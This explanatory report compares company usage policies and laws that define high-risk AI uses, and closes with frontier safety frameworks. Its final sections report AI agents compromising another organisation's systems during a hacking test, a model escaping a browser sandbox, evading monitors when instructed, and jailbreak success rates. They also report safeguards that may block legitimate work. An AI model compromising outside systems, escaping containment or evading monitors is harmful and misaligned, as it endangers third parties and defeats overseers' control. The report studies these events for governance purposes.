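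Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), published in August and effective from 15 September, limited the requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. A bank's analysts, for instance, no longer had to treat every internal report as financial advice. But the change made it unclear whether the requirements covered the recruitment tool, because the software firm sells it to another business and applicants never see the rankings. Anthropic still named employment as a high-risk field, though, which would mean little if a hiring tool were exempt because only recruiters looked at it.

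The disclosure clause had the same problem. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) records that customers had to disclose the use of AI if they presented outputs directly to individuals or consumers. An applicant who received an ordinary rejection letter from a human recruiter had arguably seen no output.

The current text resolves this by requiring disclosure to anyone subject to a decision based on a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic describes most of its 2026 changes as clarifications and, according to Cornelißen, says the duties themselves are the same. But applicants, tenants and borrowers are promised more under the new wording than under the 2025 wording.

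Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that automatically generated content for publication was no longer on the high-risk list. This follows from the new focus on individuals, since few news articles recommend anything about a particular person. But articles can still harm individuals. If an automated news site wrongly reports that a man has been convicted of fraud, its publisher may have broken Anthropic's general rule against misleading information, but the high-risk rules no longer require anyone to check the article before it is published.

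Each revision of this kind can correct a mistake in the list, though customers may have to wait for it, since Anthropic updates the policy about once a year.

### OpenAI, Google and Amazon

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Most of the 12 areas they name overlap with Anthropic's, but OpenAI adds critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, and national security and law enforcement. The 12 are examples, and the rule covers any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. This makes the rule harder to evade than a closed list, but customers can be less sure what it covers.

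In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the rule referred to high-stakes "decisions". The current version refers to "actions", and mentions transactions and submissions as well as decisions. The new wording more clearly covers an agent that files a benefit claim on someone's behalf. The agent hasn't decided anything about that person, but they could lose the benefit if it makes a mistake on the form.

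OpenAI requires only human review, while Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer who can change the result. OpenAI's policy also has no general duty to tell the person affected. Its rule is stricter for tools that give other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, where a licensed professional must be appropriately involved. The earlier rule, quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, covered providing such advice in general. The current rule refers to tools that customers build or offer to others, which makes it fairly clear that people can ask about their own health problems, such as a rash.

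OpenAI's changelog also shows how quickly a list can become outdated. In February 2021 the company clarified that customers couldn't build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Later versions moved away from detailed rules for individual kinds of application.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans customers from making automated decisions without human supervision in high-risk domains, such as employment, healthcare, housing and social welfare, if the decisions materially damage a person's rights. Because the ban covers only harmful decisions, it has much the same effect as Anthropic's exception for favourable ones, and has it in every domain. "Supervision" is a looser term than "review". A manager who looked at a weekly chart of loan refusals could claim to be supervising the system without reading any applications.

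Amazon's cloud business, AWS, asks customers for something closer to an impact assessment. Anyone using its AI services for "consequential decisions" must evaluate the risks and add suitable human oversight, testing and other safeguards (AWS, 2025). The policy also covers other companies' models that AWS supplies, so a firm using Claude through AWS has to follow both Amazon's and Anthropic's rules. Checking each candidate's ranking might meet Anthropic's requirement for review but not Amazon's requirement for testing.

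### How developers enforce the rules

Anthropic uses automated detection and monitoring to find breaches, and safeguards to block some outputs as the model produces them. It can now warn or restrict a customer if it suspects a breach, whereas under the previous version, as Rijo points out, it acted if it learned of one. The lower standard lets the company step in sooner, but also makes it more likely to act against a customer who has done nothing wrong.

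Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). In the later period it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about one for every 30 appeals. But the totals include bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, and the company doesn't say how many customers, if any, it banned for failing to review a high-risk recommendation.

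Such a failure is hard for the developer to detect. If a customer asks Claude for instructions to make a weapon, the request itself breaks the rules, but a supermarket can legitimately ask it to rank 600 applicants. Whether the supermarket has broken the rules depends on what a recruiter does afterwards, probably in different software. Google's page on enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives examples such as fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get round safety protections, but none involves a customer who left out human supervision.

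AWS has one advantage here, because its customers agree to provide information about their intended uses and their compliance on request. Amazon can therefore ask the supermarket how it checks its rankings. But Amazon doesn't have to ask, and a customer can describe a careful process that its staff don't follow.

Other people may enforce a published rule more effectively than the developer does. Cornelißen observes that a product team's customers or its own lawyers can now cite the explicit wording when the team doesn't comply. Before buying the recruitment tool, the supermarket's lawyers could ask where the review step is and refuse to sign until the software firm adds one. They couldn't do that if the rule existed only in the developer's internal guidance.

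A rejected applicant has the most reason to complain but is the least able to, partly because the usage policy is part of a contract between Anthropic and its customer, and the applicant isn't a party to it. Anthropic invites reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, but the customer doesn't have to name Claude, so the applicant may not know which company to write to.

### A duty to review and a review

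Microsoft's sensitive-use reviewers examine a project before release, while Anthropic's customers examine one output at a time after launching their product. Anthropic has no approval step for high-risk uses, but OpenAI still requires prior approval for a few uses, including law enforcement and services that resell direct access to its models.

Checking individual outputs can catch mistakes that no project review would find. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin can correct the model's prescription, which a committee that approved the software six months earlier could not have seen.

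Patterns are harder to see when people review one case at a time. Suppose the recruitment tool ranks people who took time out to raise children slightly lower than equally good applicants. Twenty recruiters in 20 shops, each reading single applications, may all find the tool's rankings defensible. To find the fault, someone has to compare the results for a large number of applicants. AWS requires this kind of testing for consequential decisions, while Anthropic leaves it to the customer's judgement.

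## The case for categories set by law

Anthropic has revised its list of high-risk uses twice since June 2024, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the changes. A job applicant, for example, has no say in the list and can't enforce it. Supporters of legal categories argue that legislators should decide which threats to safety and rights matter most, because the applicant can at least vote for or against those legislators.

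Company rules also protect people unevenly. Job applicants must be told about the AI if a software firm builds its recruitment tool on Claude, but not necessarily if it builds the same tool on an OpenAI model. A law can put the same duties on both versions, and it stops firms from undercutting more careful competitors by skipping the checks.

The EU AI Act also lets anyone, including the applicant, complain to a public authority if they think a company has broken the rules. People harmed by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain what part the AI played. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher of the two is the limit for large companies. By comparison, Anthropic's strongest sanction against a customer is to stop serving it.

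Legislators are slow, however. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021, but the Act's duties for hiring tools won't apply until December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, notes that legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the legislative process.

### Nine banned practices

The Act's top tier is a list of bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine:

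- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage
- recognising emotions in workplaces and educational institutions
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
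- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places
- generating child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent

Several bans have exceptions, and a system allowed by an exception usually counts as high-risk. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, but only under the high-risk rules.

The last ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems without adequate safeguards that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it. A provider therefore can't defend an image generator just by saying it was meant for something else. The ban's approach is close to Microsoft's practice of considering foreseeable misuse. The Act's high-risk categories, by contrast, depend mostly on the purpose the provider intended.

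### Safety components of regulated products

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act sets out one of the two ways an AI system can become high-risk. It covers products that already come under EU safety law. Annex I lists 20 such laws, on products including toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives two conditions that must both hold. The AI must be a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

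This method relies on product regulators' existing judgement about which goods are too dangerous for a manufacturer to approve alone. It works well for a surgical robot but does nothing to protect a job applicant, since product safety law has little to do with fairness.

The definition of a safety component has caused difficulty, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed it in July 2026. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar aims don't count.

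Suppose a lift has one AI system that detects people caught in the doors and another that shortens waiting times. The door system is a safety component, and the waiting-time system normally isn't. But the waiting-time system would also count as one if a fault in it could move the lift while the doors were open, whatever its maker intended.

The same regulation removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that makes AI-controlled presses will mostly follow one set of rules instead of two. How well those rules protect factory workers will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

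### Listed uses in eight areas

A system is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses that Annex III lists across eight areas.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; sorting them by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
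| Education | Admissions; evaluating learning; assessing what level of education suits someone; detecting prohibited behaviour in tests |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection; managing people at work |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; creditworthiness; risk and pricing in life and health insurance; handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim or of offending; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; profiling during investigations |
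| Migration | Polygraphs; risk assessment; examining asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges and arbitrators; influencing elections or referendums |

Only the listed uses count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives many examples of fine distinctions. An automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph stored in their passport is outside the biometrics category unless it also compares the face with a criminal database. An accounting firm's system for detecting money laundering isn't a law enforcement system, because the firm is meeting its own legal obligations and isn't acting for the police.

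The distinctions can also produce odd results for the companionship app that fell outside Anthropic's list. The app probably counts as emotion recognition if it infers that a user is lonely from their voice or typing rhythm, which are biometric data, but not if it infers this from the words they type. The user may be equally vulnerable in both cases.

One of the larger omissions from Annex III is the ranking of people who want to rent a flat. A private landlord's tool for this may therefore be outside the high-risk rules unless it evaluates the applicants' creditworthiness. Anthropic's list does name housing decisions.

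Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change the provider's intended purpose for the system. The software firm therefore can't call its recruitment tool low-risk just because a recruiter makes the final choice. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

The provider's description of that purpose strongly affects whether a system counts as high-risk. A provider of a multi-purpose system may unintentionally accept high-risk uses if it does not consistently exclude them.

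### Four exceptions

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose can still avoid high-risk status if it does one of four limited jobs, on the theory that these jobs don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission tells providers to interpret the exceptions narrowly, because the exceptions set aside rules that protect fundamental rights.

A narrow procedural task is exempt. For example, a university can use AI to sort applications by the level of study applied for, since the system only uses what applicants wrote on their forms. An immigration office can use it to scan visa files, put documents in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. The office would lose the exemption if the system labelled documents as more or less useful, hid any of them or suggested what to do next.

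A system can also improve the result of work that a person has completed. It might make a drafted text clearer, flag contradictions in a finished report or link each conclusion to the evidence for it. If an official has decided to refuse someone a benefit, the system can reword the letter or point out that two dates in it conflict. It can't replace the refusal with an approval, because the exception doesn't cover changes to anyone's rights or economic position, even favourable ones.

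The Act also exempts systems that detect patterns in past decisions, such as one that looks for inconsistencies in how a teacher marks. The Commission adds the example of a system that analyses a public office's completed eligibility checks for quality control. This exception gives AI more influence than the others, because a discrepancy it finds may lead someone to change a decision.

That influence is limited. The official must finish the assessment first, and the system can only compare it with earlier decisions. It can't infer criteria from those decisions and propose a new result. A person must re-examine the material behind the original assessment before changing anything. Even so, consistent decisions can be unfair. If most officials in an office have been too harsh, the system will flag the one who wasn't.

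The last exempt job is preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files. An official deciding a benefit claim could use AI to find the relevant law and internal guidelines, which are general information that the official still has to apply to the claimant. A system that evaluates the claim or recommends an outcome is not doing preparatory work.

Summaries are harder to classify. Anthropic exempts internal summaries, but under the Commission's reasoning a tool that summarises an asylum file might not be exempt, because choosing what to leave out can involve judging what matters.

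If a system meets one of the four conditions for exemption, its provider doesn't have to show separately that it is harmless. The European Commission accepts that some risks may remain. The rule can also be too strict, because a hiring tool that meets none of the conditions stays high-risk, however little damage it could do.

The Commission also tries to stop providers from avoiding the rules by dividing a system into parts. For example, one module might extract qualifications from CVs, a second might compare them with the job description, and a third might rank the candidates. The first module might be exempt on its own, but if the three together influence who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. The same applies to agents that work together on a listed purpose.

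### The rule on profiling

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. The recruitment tool profiles applicants because it uses their personal data to predict how well each would do the job, so it is high-risk even if its provider can describe the task as procedural or preparatory.

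A system can use personal data without profiling anyone. One that groups people by age or height without drawing conclusions about them may not be profiling them. A customs system that assesses a consignment's risk from its route, description and payment method isn't profiling either, because it evaluates goods.

The rule can also protect people other than those the decision is about. The draft gives the example of an employer that uses a system to look for departures from its usual recruitment decisions, which could fit the exemption for detecting patterns. But if the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who did the interviews, it profiles them and the employer loses the exemption. An employer might want that information to find a prejudiced interviewer, and can still collect it subject to other applicable laws, but the system must then meet the high-risk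 requirements.

### Self-classification and the draft guidelines

The provider decides whether an exception applies. Before selling the system, it must write an assessment that states the intended purpose, the listed use the system falls under, the exception it relies on and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. Legislators argued over this duty and kept it in a simplified form in 2026. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise products on sale, can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

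Microsoft depends on project teams to recognise a sensitive use, and the EU similarly depends on providers to recognise a high-risk one. An EU provider has a stronger motive to misclassify a use, because classifying it correctly may cost the provider money. But the provider has to put its reasoning in writing, and a public authority can later read it.

The guidelines would help providers and authorities reach the same answer, but the Commission is late with them. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May and consulted on it until 23 July. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but had not published a final version by early December.

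Even the final guidelines won't be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could follow the Commission's examples and still lose in court. But few authorities are likely to fine a company for doing what the Commission recommended.

### How the list changes

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law, under Article 7 of the Act. The use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least equal to that of uses already on the list. Article 7 sets out 11 factors for comparing risks:

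| Subject | What the Commission must consider |
|---|---|
| The system | Its intended purpose; how widely people use it; the data it processes; how independently it acts and whether a person can override it |
| The harm | Harm or serious concern so far; how severe it could be and how many people it could affect; how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome |
| The people affected | Whether they depend on the outcome or can opt out; whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the deployer |
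| Reasons for restraint | The benefits of the system; whether existing law already prevents the harm or offers redress |

A person's power to override the system matters when the Commission judges a whole kind of use, but not when a provider classifies its own product. The Commission can reasonably ask whether people are usually in control, while a single provider might exaggerate how closely anyone will check the system's outputs.

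A tool for ranking tenants would have a fair chance of being added to the list. People need somewhere to live, can rarely opt out of a landlord's process and have little power to challenge it. Housing could also plausibly count as an essential private service, which is one of the eight areas. The companionship app might have just as good a case on the 11 factors, but it doesn't obviously belong to any of the areas. To add it, Parliament and the member states' governments would probably have to create a new area through ordinary legislation.

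The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the governments can block any change to the list within three months of being notified, and can extend that period by three months. The Commission can also change the four exceptions through the same process.

The Act requires the Commission to review the list in Annex III every year. This partly answers the complaint that legal categories become outdated, since Anthropic revises its own list about as often. But the Commission only has to consider whether to change the list. The 2026 regulation changed the bans, the definition of a safety component and the timetable, but left Annex III as it was.

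### What high-risk status requires

The duties fall mainly on the provider. For the recruitment tool, the software firm would have to do the following:

| Duty | What it means for the firm |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for risks, reduce them and keep reviewing them for as long as the tool is in use |
| Data quality | Train and test the tool on data that meet the Act's criteria |
| Technical documentation | Show how the tool complies before putting it on sale |
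| Logging | Build the tool to record events automatically |
| Information for deployers | Supply instructions that let the supermarket interpret the rankings |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can supervise it effectively |
| Accuracy and security | Make it reliable and able to withstand errors and manipulation |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse data on how it performs |
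| Incident reports | Tell the authorities about serious incidents |

Some of these duties could reveal biases that recruiters miss when they read one application at a time. The software firm is more likely to find them because it must examine its data for bias before selling the tool and analyse the results afterwards.

The supermarket has duties as a deployer, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the tool. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and life or health insurers, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk tool. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. These deployers will have to send the results to the authorities. The supermarket probably won't need to do this assessment for its recruitment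 tool, even though the tool is high-risk.

High-risk systems can usually be released without an outside examination. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. A firm that makes a recruitment tool assesses the tool itself, declares that it complies and sells it. A Microsoft project flagged as a sensitive use gets a second opinion from a central office, so in this respect the company's procedure is stricter than the law. The law's advantage is that the authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines.

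### The 2026 delay

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. The duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that some countries had been slow to set up their authorities and the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, so the software firm would learn from the standards what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice. The European Parliament records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the others.

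The delay gives companies time to learn what the law requires, but applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants will wait 16 months longer for its protection. Some will wait even longer, because if a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules don't apply to it until its design changes significantly. The software firm could launch its recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

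The amendment strengthened enforcement in one respect. The AI Office, part of the Commission, will supervise most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would oversee it for the whole EU. National authorities would still oversee a tool that a software firm built on OpenAI's model, so two similar products could have different supervisors.

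### Presumptions and waivers in the US government

The US federal government uses a general definition supported by a list. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for how federal agencies manage their own use of AI, but it does not bind private businesses.

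The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights or safety. The Biden administration had separate categories for effects on rights and on safety. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the Trump administration merged them. Officials therefore no longer have to decide, for instance, whether a tool that rations medical care threatens patients' rights or their safety.

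The "principal basis" test is hard to meet. If a caseworker considers an AI score along with an interview and three documents, the agency might argue that the score is only one factor among several. The list limits that argument by naming uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. FairNow, which sells AI governance software, describes a list that includes control systems for critical infrastructure, law enforcement tools and federal employment decisions. In health, Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* mentions diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance. An agency can rebut the presumption by showing that a listed use is not high-impact.

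Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them, provide human oversight, and safely stop using any that don't comply. There are two main exceptions. Small, temporary pilots can be exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

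A waiver makes sense when a requirement does harm in a particular case. For example, a hospital might face more danger from switching off a warning system for tests than from leaving it on. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it. As a safeguard, agencies must release waivers publicly and report them to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The EU's exceptions depend on what a system does, so a provider can't get one by arguing that compliance would be inconvenient.

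### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The form has more than 100 questions about the project, the data, the kind of decision, how long its effects last, and the department's safeguards. Each answer earns points, and the total puts the system in one of four levels, which range from little or no effect (Level I) to effects that can be very serious and irreversible (Level IV).

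In Canada, higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more independent review of the system and fuller explanations to the people affected. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The EU applies one set of high-risk duties to everything from marking exams to assessing asylum claims. Canada's levels let a department apply lighter duties to a parking permit than to a deportation without treating the permit decision as harmless.

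A department also gets a 15% deduction from a system's impact score if it earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk. Suppose a benefits system scores 54% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III (51% to 75%). The deduction lowers its score to about 46% and moves it to Level II, where the department can let the system make final decisions without a person.

The deduction gives departments a reason to improve their systems, but it can weaken protection where it is still needed, because good documentation and consultation don't make a wrongly refused benefit any less harmful to the claimant. Adding points together can also hide one very serious answer among many low scores. The Commission avoids both problems by ignoring safeguards when it classifies a system, though its method can't distinguish a mild risk from a grave one within the same category.

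Departments must publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can compare similar systems and question the answers. The directive doesn't cover private companies. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI in business lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

### Effect-based tests in Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, defines a system as high-impact if it operates in a listed field and may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The listed fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of school pupils.

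In the EU, a listed use is high-risk unless the provider can show that an exception applies. In Korea, a system in a listed field qualifies only if it is also capable of a significant effect. The Korean test excludes more of the harmless systems but requires more judgement. A company must consider whether its system qualifies before offering it, and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer if it is unsure. The EU's help desk offers advice, but the provider still classifies the system itself. The Korean government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will apply the test.

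Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit. Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reported in May that the new law would take effect on 1 January 2027, but that a legal challenge from the AI company xAI could delay it.

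The new law drops the term "high-risk" and covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision about someone. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, defines consequential decisions as those about access to, eligibility for, or compensation related to education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services. The law therefore covers the landlord's ranking tool, which the EU's list leaves out. Its main requirements concern documentation, transparency and the rights of the people affected, so it is less demanding for developers than the EU's high-risk rules.

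Legal categories are evidently less stable than their supporters might hope. A firm that spent 2025 preparing for Colorado's old law had to redo parts of that work, and firms in Europe had to change their plans when the dates moved. Anthropic's customers have also had to adapt to new rules, but they had at least several weeks' notice of each version and could use it once it arrived.

Colorado also differs from the EU in looking at how people actually use a system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology "used to materially influence" a consequential decision. If an employer summarises a year of meeting minutes with an ordinary tool and uses the result to decide whom to promote, that use could bring the tool under the Colorado law even if its developer never foresaw it. The tool's original purpose wouldn't be high-risk in the EU, but by giving it a new, high-risk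 purpose, the employer could become its provider and take on all the duties that the software firm would have had.

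## The case for sorting by model capability and by customer

Rules based on a system's intended or actual use do little to stop someone who lies about their purpose and does the damage quickly. A thief who wants a model to find flaws in a bank's software can easily claim to work for the bank. By the time the developer closes the thief's account, the money is gone. For the gravest harms, supporters of capability thresholds therefore want developers to assess what a model could help anyone do, and to have safeguards ready before anyone gets access.

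A declared purpose is even less useful when a model causes harm without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised another organisation's systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and data. The declared use was a developer's own test, which few lists of dangerous uses would include.

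### How OpenAI chooses what to track

A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on the most dangerous abilities of its most advanced models. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. It judges that cybersecurity meets all five but persuasion does not. It explains the decision on persuasion only briefly, so which of the criteria persuasion meets is debatable.

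The risk must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm. For example, a model might find an unknown flaw in the software that controls a power grid and write code that an attacker could use to cut off the electricity. Persuasion could also lead to severe harm if a model wrote propaganda that led to a riot, but that path depends on how thousands of readers react.

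The risk must also be measurable. Testers can give a model a well-defended program to attack and see whether the attack works. They can also measure whether a chatbot changes people's answers to a questionnaire, but those answers are weak evidence of whether the chatbot could start a riot.

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A large attack on hospitals or banks could do that. OpenAI says it excludes persuasion because the framework covers only harms this severe. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because a manipulated election could do a country enormous damage without killing anyone or causing a financial loss that can be measured.

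The fourth criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost, or with as little skill, using the tools of about 2021. Criminals were breaking into computers long before then, but an amateur couldn't run an operation that needed a skilled team. Governments also ran propaganda campaigns before 2021, but AI makes these cheaper, so persuasion could arguably pass this test.

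Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. People feel a power cut at once. False beliefs usually spread more slowly, which gives others time to rebut them, although a country can't easily rerun an election they have affected.

Nuclear and radiological weapons aren't a tracked category either, for a different reason. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building such weapons faces large physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear and radiological weapons and tests whether they do. But the measurability criterion means a grave danger can get less formal treatment because it is hard to test.

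The 2025 revision divided experts, according to Fortune (2025). Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, criticized it. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but it now releases more dangerous models if it considers the safeguards sufficient.

### Other developers' frameworks

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for much the same dangers, but in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, a category close to the one OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. Microsoft's framework does not include manipulation. Experienced developers evidently disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to track.

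Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. Earlier versions of its policy tied capabilities to numbered AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers those levels only in an appendix. It relies more on published risk reports, with provision for outside review, and separately recommends safety measures for the whole industry. A report can cover dangers that the company didn't foresee when it set a threshold, but outsiders may find it harder to tell when the company has broken a promise.

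These are all company policies, and competition can weaken them. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on competitors.

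### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI has two thresholds for each tracked category.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
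| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or sustains five times the 2024 rate of progress |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft during development, and in biology and cybersecurity it must have safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further work until it has specified them.

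OpenAI estimates what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that rarely refuses and giving it the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

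GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Astra had a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In an assessment directed by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer.

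OpenAI responded by isolating risky work from the internet and monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model itself, so OpenAI also uses other systems to look for dangerous requests and suspicious accounts.

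Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. But smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls, so the halt was not complete. OpenAI could reply that it did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September, when the new requirements were in place. In 2025, it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but in mid-August 2026 it was still planning the revision.

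OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary tests, but was better at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. A safeguard that works on one model may work less well on a more capable one, so developers need to test the safeguards again as well as the model.

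OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Verified access

Developers can reduce that burden by relaxing the safeguards for customers they have checked, as Anthropic does through its cybersecurity and life sciences programmes. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The conditions below applied at the end of November 2026.

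| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Adults, businesses and governments | Approved businesses and similar organisations |
| Typical work | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, testing repairs | Authorised simulated attacks, controlled research into new flaws |
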